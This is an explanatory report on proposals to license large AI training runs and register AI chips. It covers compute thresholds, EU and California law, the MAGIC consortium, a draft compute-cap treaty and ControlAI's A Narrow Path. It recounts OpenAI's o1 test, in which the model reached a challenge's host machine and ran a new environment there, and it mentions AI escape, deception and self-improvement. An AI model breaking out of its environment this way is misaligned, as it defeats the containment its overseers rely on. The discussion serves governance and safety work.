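# International licensing of large AI training runs, with registration of AI chips

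## Compute thresholds, licences and chip registers

International licensing of AI training is a proposal for controlling the most powerful AI systems through the computing hardware needed to build them. Under the published plans, anyone who wanted to train a system using more than a set amount of computation would first need permission, either from an international body or from a national regulator applying internationally agreed rules. The plans usually add a register of AI chips to help inspectors detect large unlicensed runs. No such licence exists today. The European Union and California have laws that also use computation thresholds, but they impose much lighter duties.

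A modern AI model is a neural network, which uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. These numbers start out more or less random. In a training run, developers feed the network text or other data, compare its predictions with the actual data, and adjust the numbers to reduce the error, repeating this for weeks or months on thousands of chips working together. The run begins with pre-training on a broad range of data. Developers then refine the model by training it on smaller, more specific datasets (fine-tuning) or by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning).

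The arithmetic in a training run is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The total number of FLOP used to train a model, called "training compute", measures the size of the run. FLOP/s means operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. The totals are so large that they are usually written as powers of ten. A run of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the size of a run of 10^25.

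A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a run.

### Why regulators count operations

A regulator who wants to act before a dangerous model exists has no model to test, but can work out the training run's total FLOP in advance from the planned number of chips and days. The run also leaves evidence that the regulator can use to check the total afterwards. Because a run near the frontier costs millions of dollars and needs specialised hardware, a high compute threshold does not affect universities and small companies.

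Chips are also much easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, points out that data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, while chips are physical objects that sit in large, detectable data centres. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. (The board consists of independent scientists, and its brief is advice, not UN policy.)

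Compute thresholds depend on a link between training compute and what a model can do, and the two are related, but only loosely. Researchers have found "scaling laws", mathematical relationships in which a model's prediction error falls regularly as training compute, data and parameters grow together. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites GPT-3, an OpenAI language model whose early versions scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication until performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Critics argue that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying progress is gradual. The paper replies that all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate, since a sum is either correct or incorrect.

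A regulator cannot tell from a FLOP figure which abilities a model will turn out to have. The article therefore recommends using the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with some mechanism for updating it. The threshold's placement matters more under licensing than under disclosure. A badly placed threshold in a disclosure law gives a harmless developer some paperwork or lets a risky one skip it, whereas in a licensing regime it can block a harmless run or allow a dangerous one.

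### From chips to FLOP

The calculation itself is short:

C = N × p × u × t

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, p the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, u the share of that peak the run achieves, and t the duration in seconds. The share u is always below 1 because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, gives the same formula with different letters.

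Take 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. The Commission puts the H100's peak at 989 trillion operations per second, which is near enough to 10^15. Suppose the run achieves 40% of that and lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

This run passes the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP on its 29th day but never reaches the Californian threshold of 10^26. To reach that, the developer would need either 289 days or, keeping to 100 days, about 29,000 chips. Training more slowly doesn't avoid a threshold of this kind, because the total is the same however long the run takes. The formula also explains the H100-equivalent, a unit often used in the treaty proposals, in which a chip with twice the computing power of an H100 counts as two.

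Training compute can also be estimated from the model instead of the chips. For many "dense" large language models, which use every parameter to process every piece of text, it is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 14.4 trillion tokens therefore takes the same 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A small model can still require a large training run if it is trained on enough data. In the Commission's own examples, a model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, while a model six times larger took only 7.5 × 10^22. Because one method relies on chip logs and the other on the model's design, an inspector can compare their results to catch a false declaration.

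The difficult part is deciding which operations to count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that no agreed standard exists and that most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run. The European Commission also counts fine-tuning and the computation a developer spends on generating private synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. If the developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. A developer may leave out safety testing, failed experiments, and exploratory research that produces only lessons for the researchers. It may also leave out the training of the "parent" model in distillation, the technique of training one model on the outputs of another. A company that distils a very large model can therefore get some of that model's ability while declaring much less computation.

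The Commission also accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure. A provider could therefore report 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a run that used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. That error is tolerable when the consequence is a notification, but a treaty that made unlicensed training a serious violation would need a tighter rule. Its parties would also have to agree on one list of what counts towards the threshold.

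### Four rules that look alike

Discussions of this subject often run together four different rules. Suppose a company owns the 10,000 H100s and is planning the 100-day run.

Under a notification rule, the company has to tell an authority about the run but doesn't have to wait for an answer. Knowing about the run may be very useful, but the rule doesn't give the authority the power to block it.

A licence is permission to train, which the company must obtain before the run starts and which the authority can refuse or later withdraw. Some plans also set a prohibition threshold above the licensing threshold, beyond which all training is forbidden.

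A chip register records who holds AI chips, how many and where, and is updated as factories make chips and owners sell or move them. The 10,000 H100s belong on it even if they are still in their crates and the company has no plans for them. (How inspectors would trace undeclared chips is a large, separate problem.) A register alone does not show what the chips are used for. That requires chip-use verification, methods for checking whether known chips are, for example, training a new model or serving an existing one to customers.

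A stock cap limits how many chips a company or a state may hold, whatever it uses them for. With a register but no cap, a state could legally own ten million chips if it registered them all.

A licence or notification threshold applies to C, the total compute in the formula. A register gives an authority N, the number of chips, and p, their speed. The authority can then calculate the fastest possible run, but can't tell whether anyone is carrying one out. A stock cap limits N, so any forbidden run would take longer.

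People confuse the rules partly because some of them can easily develop into others. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a reporting system in which developers notify their own government, or an international body, before training a highly capable model. Companies that rent out computing power then check that the notification exists before giving the developer access to large numbers of chips. The board observes that this could enable a licensing system, which would only require adding an official with the power to refuse. The board also lists the total number of AI chips in use among the things that a verification system could track, and this count would be the beginning of a register. Developers can get around checks that depend on where the hardware is by renting data centre capacity in another jurisdiction, which the board gives as a reason for doing this internationally.

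### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest of the thresholds that matter for frontier models. Under Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which place it in the class "with systemic risk", if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. Under Article 55, providers must also test their models, including with adversarial tests that try to provoke bad behaviour, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission must amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

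The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to take a model off the market is a little like the power to withdraw a licence, but it applies to the product, and providers don't need the Commission's approval to start training.

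California set its threshold ten times higher. *California SB 53* (2025) covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law sets broad headings for the framework, but the developer decides what it contains, and no official approves the training run or the model's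 release.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Models below a fixed threshold can therefore become more capable over time, which is one reason the definitions might need updating.

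New York and Illinois have followed California with laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington. The institute considers compulsory transparency the right place to start, because prescriptive rules can't keep up with changes in the technology. This is also an argument against licensing, and probably a stronger one, because a licensing authority has to specify in advance what a developer must do to get permission.

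The first compute threshold to take effect anywhere was a US federal one, set by President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. The order required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. Companies also had to declare any computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP/s, along with its location and total power. That is about 100,000 H100s in one place, so the order contained a rudimentary chip register for very large holders only. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office in January 2025. In late July 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that the US government was close to finishing a framework for evaluating advanced models before their release. The framework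 was officially voluntary, though Hess noted doubts about how voluntary it would be in practice, and it was still unclear which models would count as frontier models.

The thresholds in force trigger disclosure and risk management requirements. Neither the EU nor California requires a developer to get permission for a training run because of its size.

### Official action between states

No international agreement between governments comes close to a licence for training runs. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Wu reported for the Associated Press that the two countries agreed in September 2026, after a three-day summit in Washington, to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also planned a dialogue on AI for November to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the official wording reproduced by ChinaTechNews in *U.S. And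 China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The channel would be valuable in a crisis and might one day carry notifications of large training runs, but neither government promised to limit or declare anything.

The most ambitious official proposal is the "Manchester Compact" on AI, which British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for on 30 November 2026 as the centrepiece of the UK's 2027 G20 presidency. The Prime Minister's Office, in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), listed four guardrails: people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks; and the technology should serve the public and stay out of the wrong hands. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before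 the next G20 meeting, in Miami. It is an AI safety or security institute (AISI), a state body that tests advanced AI models.

Burnham's government wants common international safeguards first and a dedicated British AI law afterwards, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 4 December the Greek news site Enikos, in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), summarised reporting by Politico that Burnham's first task at the G20 would be to reach consensus on technical standards for advanced AI, and that the plan has to overcome American reservations, Chinese ambitions and disagreements inside the British government. The four guardrails do not include a compute threshold, a chip register or a requirement to get permission before training. A licensing authority could most plausibly develop from the third guardrail, independent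 checks on developers, if the G20 countries ever gave the inspectors the power to stop a training run.

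## The Multinational AGI Consortium and the 2023 treaty for a global compute cap

The official initiatives of 2026 leave companies free to train whatever they can afford. By contrast, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, October 2023) proposed a single international laboratory with the sole right to develop advanced AI, while its member states enforced a moratorium on such development by everyone else. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a term with no settled definition. One description quoted in the paper is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

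The case for a monopoly rests mostly on the need to intervene before a model is finished. Other proposals of the period relied on testing a model after a company had built it. Hausenloy and colleagues think that is too late, since a system may improve rapidly during training, and they point out that governments control biological weapons without waiting for someone to engineer them first. Acting earlier means watching a training run continuously and being able to abort it. They conclude that all such work has to happen in one tightly controlled place, with a ban everywhere else. That doesn't quite follow, because inspectors posted to several companies could also watch runs and stop them, roughly as under a licensing system.

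### Four features of the consortium

The authors want MAGIC to be exclusive, safety-focused, highly secure and collectively supported.

Exclusivity means that nobody outside the consortium may train a model above a set amount of compute, for which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10^24 FLOP. Each member state would order cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to block larger runs on its territory, and member states would verify one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues expect this to require no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' runs. That may be true of rented chips, but a developer that owns its data centres has no cloud company to track or block its runs.

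For the longer term, the paper proposes controls on the chips. In 2023 most companies could buy H100s, and nobody kept track of the chips. The paper quotes an estimate by Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power, that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could assemble enough for a frontier run. It predicts that this number will grow as chips become cheaper and more powerful. It therefore suggests a "chip directory" (an early version of a chip register) and export controls on AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment for states that stay outside the treaty or break its rules. The paper doesn't explain how the directory would work. It acknowledges that the arrangement depends on compute remaining a good proxy for ability, and recommends that MAGIC lower the threshold as algorithms improve.

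MAGIC would put safety before speed in its laboratory. It would start by experimenting with models at the level of the largest then available, such as GPT-4, and try to produce equally capable systems that were provably safe. If that worked, it would move slowly to more capable ones. If it couldn't prove safety, it would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

The authors concede that they have little empirical evidence for the safer designs they hope for. They also warn that research into such designs could be misused. One way to make AI easier to understand is to get the same ability out of a smaller neural network. If that technique leaked, other developers could apply it to the largest models and make them much more powerful. MAGIC would therefore have to vet its safety research before sharing it, even with researchers from member states.

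This is one reason for the third feature, security on the level of a nuclear weapons programme. The laboratory's sensitive computers would not be connected to the internet. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and face prison for disclosing secrets. Non-compete clauses would stop them from joining similar projects afterwards. The suggested site is a neutral location such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

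The MAGIC proposal cites the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, as evidence that such secrecy is possible. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and kept its secret from the public, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. MAGIC would have most reason to fear the same kind of theft by a rival state. The proposal also acknowledges that one closed laboratory may make slower progress than many independent groups. It offers a compromise of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, which would be harder to secure.

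Collective support means a treaty that any country can join, perhaps championed at first by the United States and China. The main attraction for smaller states is a share of the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first benefits to be scientific results from narrow AI systems like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Such knowledge costs almost nothing to share, so MAGIC could give it to every member after checking that the release was safe. Much later, member states might deploy general-purpose systems that automate a large part of the economy. They would then have to divide the profits fairly, but the paper gives no formula for doing so.

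To limit the risk of theft, the paper proposes that many states join the moratorium but only a few take part in the most advanced research. A small state would give up its right to train large models in return for benefits from a laboratory that its scientists might never enter. The paper argues that this would still be better than the state's current position, in which a few companies make the decisions and it has no say.

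### What the proposal leaves out

Hausenloy and colleagues say that they do not address political feasibility or the laws and rules needed to enforce the ban. They sketch only a possible first step, in which the United States and a few other countries that host most advanced developers impose national moratoriums that become the basis of a treaty.

The paper also has no voting rule, no budget and no procedure for choosing MAGIC's leaders. These are serious gaps in a plan for a monopoly on a technology it describes as extremely powerful. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses the general idea of a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory, and calls it potentially one of the most radical expansions of the power of international organisations in history. It warns that, in the worst case, an oppressive or illegitimate government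 could capture the central body and monopolise the technology. It argues that the desirability of such a project would depend largely on its governance structure, and that it is far from clear whether any existing proposal has a satisfactory one.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note that its author presents as work in progress, is a more recent attempt to fill the gap. It would give the United States 52% of the votes, because the United States seems unlikely to support an arrangement it does not dominate. Major decisions would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, all of whom would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres. China could join but would not be a founder, on the presumption that the United States would not agree to that. This plan is very different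 from a neutral laboratory jointly championed by the two powers, and probably closer to what the United States would accept.

### *Taking control* and its three tiers

*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) turned the consortium proposal into recommendations for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. In this version, MAGIC would do research, set and enforce compute limits for the rest of the world, certify national regulators, and maintain a "kill switch" for quickly halting a training run or withdrawing a model from use.

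The proposed limits create three tiers. Above a "moratorium threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, only MAGIC may develop AI. Below a lower "danger threshold", MAGIC leaves developers alone. Between the two, a company may train if it first convinces a MAGIC-certified regulator that the risk of human extinction is acceptably low.

The middle tier is a response to "responsible scaling" policies, under which AI companies voluntarily promise to test their models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards as those abilities appear. Miotti and Wasil object that such policies treat development as safe until a test shows otherwise. They want the burden of proof on the developer, as in nuclear power. A company might have to show, for example, that it understands how its system reaches conclusions, that the system cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or that tricking it into breaking its rules would cost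 more than $100,000. They concede that AI experts do not know how to demonstrate safety this way. A strict regulator would therefore have to refuse every application, so the middle tier would also amount to a ban.

The choice of 10^24 FLOP is also fairly rough. Miotti and Wasil describe it as about the size of ChatGPT. They argue that existing systems already matched people on many intellectual tasks, that several experts expected AGI within years, and that the vast majority of AI development used far less compute. These are reasons for drawing a line near the frontier of 2023, but they don't show that danger begins at that particular number. MAGIC would revise it over time. If the threshold were too high, someone could build AGI outside the consortium, and if it were too low, the ban would delay harmless work. (The paper's own sentence on this has the two the wrong way round.)

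Miotti and Wasil hoped that most of the major AI powers would sign the treaty within a year, but no government adopted their plan. Under it, the United States or Britain would begin with a national compute cap, a government database of large AI projects and regular emergency drills, one of which might involve withdrawing ChatGPT for a few minutes. A second summit, six months after the first, would consider the treaty. Members would get technical expertise from MAGIC, while states that stayed out would face export controls on advanced chips and perhaps sanctions.

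### The treaty text

Miotti and Wasil also drafted the treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). It uses the same tiers and specifies a lower threshold of 10^21 FLOP, but differs from the policy paper on two important points.

| Training compute | Miotti and Wasil | *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden to everyone except MAGIC | Forbidden, with no exception for an international body |
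| Between the thresholds | Allowed if the developer shows that extinction risk is acceptably low | Allowed if the developer shows that it follows appropriate regulations and safeguards |
| Below the danger threshold | Unaffected | No duties based on compute, though states may add their own |

The treaty's test for the middle tier is much easier to pass. Its examples of safeguards include information security, probabilistic risk assessments, predictions of dangerous capabilities and third-party audits. A developer can do all of these without proving that its model is safe.

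Both thresholds are low. The cluster of 10,000 H100s in the earlier example would pass 10^21 FLOP in about four minutes and 10^24 on the third day. A single H100 would pass 10^21 in a month, and 1,000 of them would pass 10^24 in the same time. The 600-million-parameter model among the European Commission's examples falls well inside the regulated tier. The ban begins at a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. Because the ban covers possession and use as well as development, and makes no exception for existing models, states would have to take every model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP out of service.

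The draft treaty defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers do most large-scale training with 16-bit or shorter numbers because this is faster. Read literally, the definition would leave most of a modern training run uncounted, though a revision could easily fix this.

Article II also requires states to prohibit human-level AI, superintelligence and other highly dangerous systems, whatever their training compute. This could cover a dangerous model that better algorithms let developers train with less compute than the threshold. But the treaty has no test for when a system has reached human level. It defines the term as human-level performance "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks", which could be read to include the leading models of 2026 or to exclude all of them.

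At first, the member states can change the thresholds, and they must meet in Geneva at least once a year to review them. The text has no voting rule for these meetings. Under Article VI, the members also agree to negotiate the creation of an international agency, which would take over adjusting both thresholds. The agency could lift the moratorium threshold if it acquired "compelling evidence" that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

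The treaty's requirements on chips are minimal. It doesn't cap the stock of chips, but each state must report the amount and location of "large concentrations of advanced hardware" to international authorities. Advanced hardware means chips that can be used to build a system above the danger threshold, which covers even a single H100, but the treaty never defines a large concentration. A state could therefore set a cut-off that leaves out clusters big enough to break the ban. The reporting system must allow inspectors to verify that declared facilities are not training forbidden models and to detect secret facilities. The treaty doesn't explain how inspectors would do either, and the members still have to negotiate a protocol for letting independent evaluators into their territory.

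States themselves are mainly responsible for dealing with violations. Each must investigate credible threats, report suspected developers of highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council, protect whistleblowers, and practise stopping a training run before or just after it crosses the moratorium threshold. A hotline would connect national leaders. States must settle disputes about compliance by negotiation or other peaceful means. The draft sets no penalties, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto action by the Security Council. The treaty might work well against a company that defied its own government, but it would do much less to deter a major power from cheating.

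A state may also leave with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes similar clauses in several arms control treaties. North Korea used one to leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still do not recognise its withdrawal.

### One licence instead of many

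MAGIC would have permission from its founding to train above the moratorium threshold, without applying to an outside authority before each run as an ordinary licensee would. Nobody else could apply. In effect, the members would issue a single licence, with no expiry date, covering all of MAGIC's runs. *Taking control* keeps something like ordinary licensing for the tier below.

ControlAI, the campaign group where Miotti and Wasil both worked in 2023, later proposed licensing many developers. Any company planning to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP could apply for a training licence by presenting detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that proved too dangerous. Cloud companies and data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s, roughly 100 H100s, would need a compute licence, which would require them to track their hardware and check who their customers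 were.

A single licence is much easier to enforce than many. Inspectors who find a run above 10^24 FLOP outside MAGIC know it is illegal without having to judge anyone's safety plan. With many licensees, a regulator has to assess every application, and competing companies have a reason to do only as much safety work as the regulator demands. Forethought expects a monopoly to reduce racing and allow more time for dealing with risks. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* adds that if the joint project is very large, a participant is less likely to be hiding another of similar size.

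The main drawback is the concentration of power. If a regulator licenses five companies and one turns out to be reckless, it can withdraw that company's licence and let the other four continue. MAGIC's members would have no alternative laboratory, and Finke warns that a successful global project could become powerful relative to any single member state. Forethought also lists reduced innovation as a drawback. It still tentatively favours an international project, though the danger of concentrated power is one of its main hesitations.

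### The objection to an exempt consortium

In the online discussion of the treaty, one reader welcomed the absence of an exemption from the text and criticised the one in the policy paper. The reader argued that if nobody knows how to build AGI safely, which is the argument for a compute cap, it doesn't matter whether a company, an army or an international organisation builds it, because the system could escape control despite any amount of security. A better choice of threshold wouldn't help either. If the threshold is low enough that crossing it is certainly safe, countries will want to cross it for their own important projects, and if it is high enough to leave doubt, MAGIC shouldn't cross it either. The reader also thought people could accept a rule with no exceptions, but not one that declared a technology too dangerous for them and then handed it to a supposedly more responsible group.

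With a cap at 10^24 FLOP, pressure from excluded countries looks like the more immediate problem. Developers have since trained many models with more compute than that without causing the catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent, and governments would know what they were giving up. For systems well beyond today's, the argument about safety is much harder to rebut.

The best reply in the proponents' writings is that the exemption is conditional. *Taking control* would let MAGIC develop powerful systems only once its researchers and world leaders have "compelling affirmative evidence" that they can do so safely. Hausenloy and colleagues would have it start at the level of existing models and stop if it could not prove safety. Miotti adds in *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe* that the laboratory would be free of competitive pressure and would share its breakthroughs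 only after showing them to be safe. He compares the arrangement to research on engineering lethal pathogens, which governments either ban or confine to laboratories with very high biosafety levels.

A company that pauses may lose its market to a rival, whereas MAGIC could wait ten years and still be the only laboratory in the field. This is a good answer to the claim that it makes no difference who builds the system. The comparison with pathogens is weaker, because biologists have tested methods for containing a virus, and no such methods exist for a system more intelligent than the people containing it.

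The reply also depends on who judges the evidence. Under the treaty text, the agency that wants to build the system decides whether its own evidence is compelling. *Taking control* involves world leaders, who may be under pressure to deliver the promised benefits, and does not say how they would decide. An outside body with the power to refuse each larger run would answer much of the objection, though MAGIC would then hold an ordinary licence. Since Miotti and Wasil accept that nobody yet knows how to demonstrate safety, a strict judge would for now hold MAGIC to the same limit as everyone else.

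Later plans differ on the exemption. *A Narrow Path* includes an international laboratory, called GUARD, and a ban on competitors. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation, exempts nobody. According to Finke, MIRI's researchers make a cautious, globally monitored development project one condition for ending their agreement, so the joint laboratory would come after the ban rather than operate under an exception to it.

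## A Narrow Path

ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in 2024, a year after the consortium proposal. It keeps the joint laboratory but places it in the second stage of a longer plan, which begins with laws each country can pass on its own. The plan also has a more specific goal, which is to prevent superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans across a general range of tasks) while leaving most other AI development alone.

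The plan has three phases. In Phase 0 ("Safety"), countries set up regulators and pass laws that should stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1 ("Stability"), they create international institutions so that those laws survive competition between states. Phase 2 ("Flourishing") is for working out how to build AI that could transform science and the economy while staying under human control.

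Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, explained the figure of 20 years in an October 2024 interview on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He said a fixed number makes planners ask whether their measures would hold for that long, not just whether they would help a bit. He also thinks governments and scientists need about that much time to build new institutions and a new science. ControlAI expected superintelligence within 3 to 15 years. The lower figure came partly from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the upper one allowed for scaling to slow down and progress to come from better algorithms instead.

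### Compute as a stand-in for intelligence

If anyone could measure intelligence, the rule could be simple. Regulators would find the level at which an AI system could overpower people, subtract a safety margin and forbid any system above that limit. Miotti compares the present situation to the study of heat before thermometers, when people could feel that one pot of water was hotter than another but could not measure the difference.

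Training compute is the best substitute Miotti knows of, though he accepts that it isn't always reliable. He told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that the Chinchilla scaling laws, which showed a better way to divide a compute budget between model size and data, had brought massive gains from the same budget. OpenAI's o1 got better answers by computing for longer on each question, and a training threshold doesn't count that compute because it is used after training.

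The plan therefore has a fail-safe. Regulators would test AI systems on the tasks that remote workers do, and treat any system that outperformed those workers as if it had crossed a compute threshold, however small its training run. Miotti reasons that humans can develop AI, so a system with general human competence could develop it too, and much faster. Miotti wants governments to turn the test into a formal benchmark, with the AISIs as the obvious place to start.

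This is a sensible addition because it tests something much closer to the regulator's concern, but a regulator can't apply it until the model exists. It may also cover more systems than ControlAI would like. Miotti expects AI to automate the vast majority of labour even without superintelligence, and many of the systems doing that work would presumably outperform remote workers.

The compute thresholds also have to fall as algorithms improve. Under ControlAI's later policy briefs, an AI Safety Board would set the thresholds with advice from a group of scientists. The briefs contain no schedule or formula for lowering them, so whether they keep pace with algorithms would depend on how quickly the board acts.

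### The three licences

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a short brief for governments, restates the licensing system with specific thresholds. A national regulator would grant all the licences, and ControlAI suggests turning each country's AISI into that regulator. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI*, sent to the US government in March 2025, has the same thresholds and a few more conditions.

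| Licence | Who needs it | What the holder must show or do |
|---|---|---|
| Training licence | A developer planning a run above 10^25 FLOP | Present detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that proves too dangerous |
| Compute licence | A cloud provider or data centre above 10^17 FLOP/s | Track its hardware and check who its customers are |
| Application licence | A developer building an application on a licensed model | Keep any changes to the model within the safety rules and, in the American version, declare the application's purpose and sector |

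The training licence has the same threshold as the European Union's systemic risk category, but the developer has to wait for a decision. In the general version of the brief, the applicant's plans must match the commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. This test is much easier than the one in *Taking control*, because a company can write a good plan for shutting down a model without understanding the model.

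The compute licence would cover surprisingly small data centres. At 40% of peak speed, a data centre at the threshold would need almost eight years to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP. The threshold in President Biden's reporting rule for clusters was a thousand times higher. The low threshold is meant to stop developers from avoiding the training licence by renting many small clusters and combining them. But because the rule applies to the hardware's capacity rather than its use, it would also cover universities and medium-sized companies with no plans to train anything large.

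Hardware tracking is the closest these briefs come to a chip register. But the duty falls on licence holders, and ControlAI doesn't specify whether they would send their records to the regulator or just keep them. Chips still in a warehouse, or in a cluster just below the threshold, would not appear in anyone's records.

The application licence would probably affect the largest number of companies. A firm that built a medical assistant on top of a licensed model would need one. Approval would be automatic unless the firm had made the model significantly more capable, and the firm would still need any permission that medical regulators require. The American version includes the declaration of sector because ControlAI wants to stop a company from developing a dangerous general-purpose model while seeking approval for only one narrow use.

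### Who can shut a model down

A Phase 0 regulator could stop a training run or a whole project, permanently withdraw a licence, have teams fired and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases it could dissolve a company and auction off its assets.

It could also order a shutdown in an emergency. The plan makes both the compute provider and the developer responsible for carrying it out, so cloud companies would have to build the mechanism in advance. If a developer refused to shut down a model, the cloud company could still cut it off.

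One early reader pointed out that a shutdown would cost the provider and the developer a lot of money, so they might hesitate when one was needed. The reader suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly. After noticing that the plan also calls for controls built into the chips, the reader concluded that shutdown by companies was probably a stopgap until those controls became widespread. The later briefs give the AI Safety Board the power to order the shutdown of models and applications, but the companies would still have to carry out the order.

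None of this works once a model's weights have leaked or its developer has published them, because a regulator can send an order to ten cloud companies but not to everyone who has a copy.

### The bans that do not depend on compute

The licences cover only large runs and large clusters. For everything else, Phase 0 relies on bans, which apply to models of any size. In the general brief, a developer who breaks a ban can lose its licences, have its AI systems deleted and face criminal charges.

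The broadest ban is on superintelligence, meaning that no AI may surpass human intelligence in general tasks. As with the 2023 treaty's ban on human-level AI, it is hard to tell when a system has reached the banned level, and ControlAI's best answer so far is the remote-worker test.

Another ban covers systems that break out of the environment their developers put them in. Miotti's example is an incident from OpenAI's testing of o1 in 2024. The testers gave the model a computer security challenge that was accidentally broken. The model gained access to the machine hosting the challenge, started a new environment there and solved the challenge in it. It never left the server, and Miotti acknowledges that people dispute whether this counts as breaking out. He takes the dispute as a reason to let outside inspectors decide. In the later versions, the regulator may also forbid a system to use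 outside networks even with its developer's permission, if the access is too broad to be safe.

The ban on "unbounded" AI is harder to satisfy. Miotti wants AI developers to be able to state in advance what a system will not be able to do, just as an engineer can calculate how many cars a bridge will hold before it is built. This is fairly easy for narrow systems. A program that looks for cancer in medical images won't hack computers, and AlphaFold produces only protein structures. The developer of a general-purpose model would need a safety case, a structured argument that the model won't use certain dangerous abilities. Miotti suggests that a developer might show that the training data contained no chemistry and that the model hadn't learned any indirectly.

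Miotti believes general systems can be bounded in principle, but told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that nobody has done it yet. This matters for the training licence because every licensee would also have to obey the ban on unbounded AI, and developers still discover new abilities in their models months after release. A strict regulator would therefore have to forbid all general-purpose models, including those below 10^25 FLOP. If the regulator accepted weaker evidence, the ban would add little to the risk plan the developer had already submitted.

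### "Found systems" and AIs improving AIs

ControlAI considers the ban on AIs improving other AIs essential because any other limit fails without it. If a system below the threshold can design a better successor, and the successor can do the same, development soon moves too fast for people to follow, let alone regulate.

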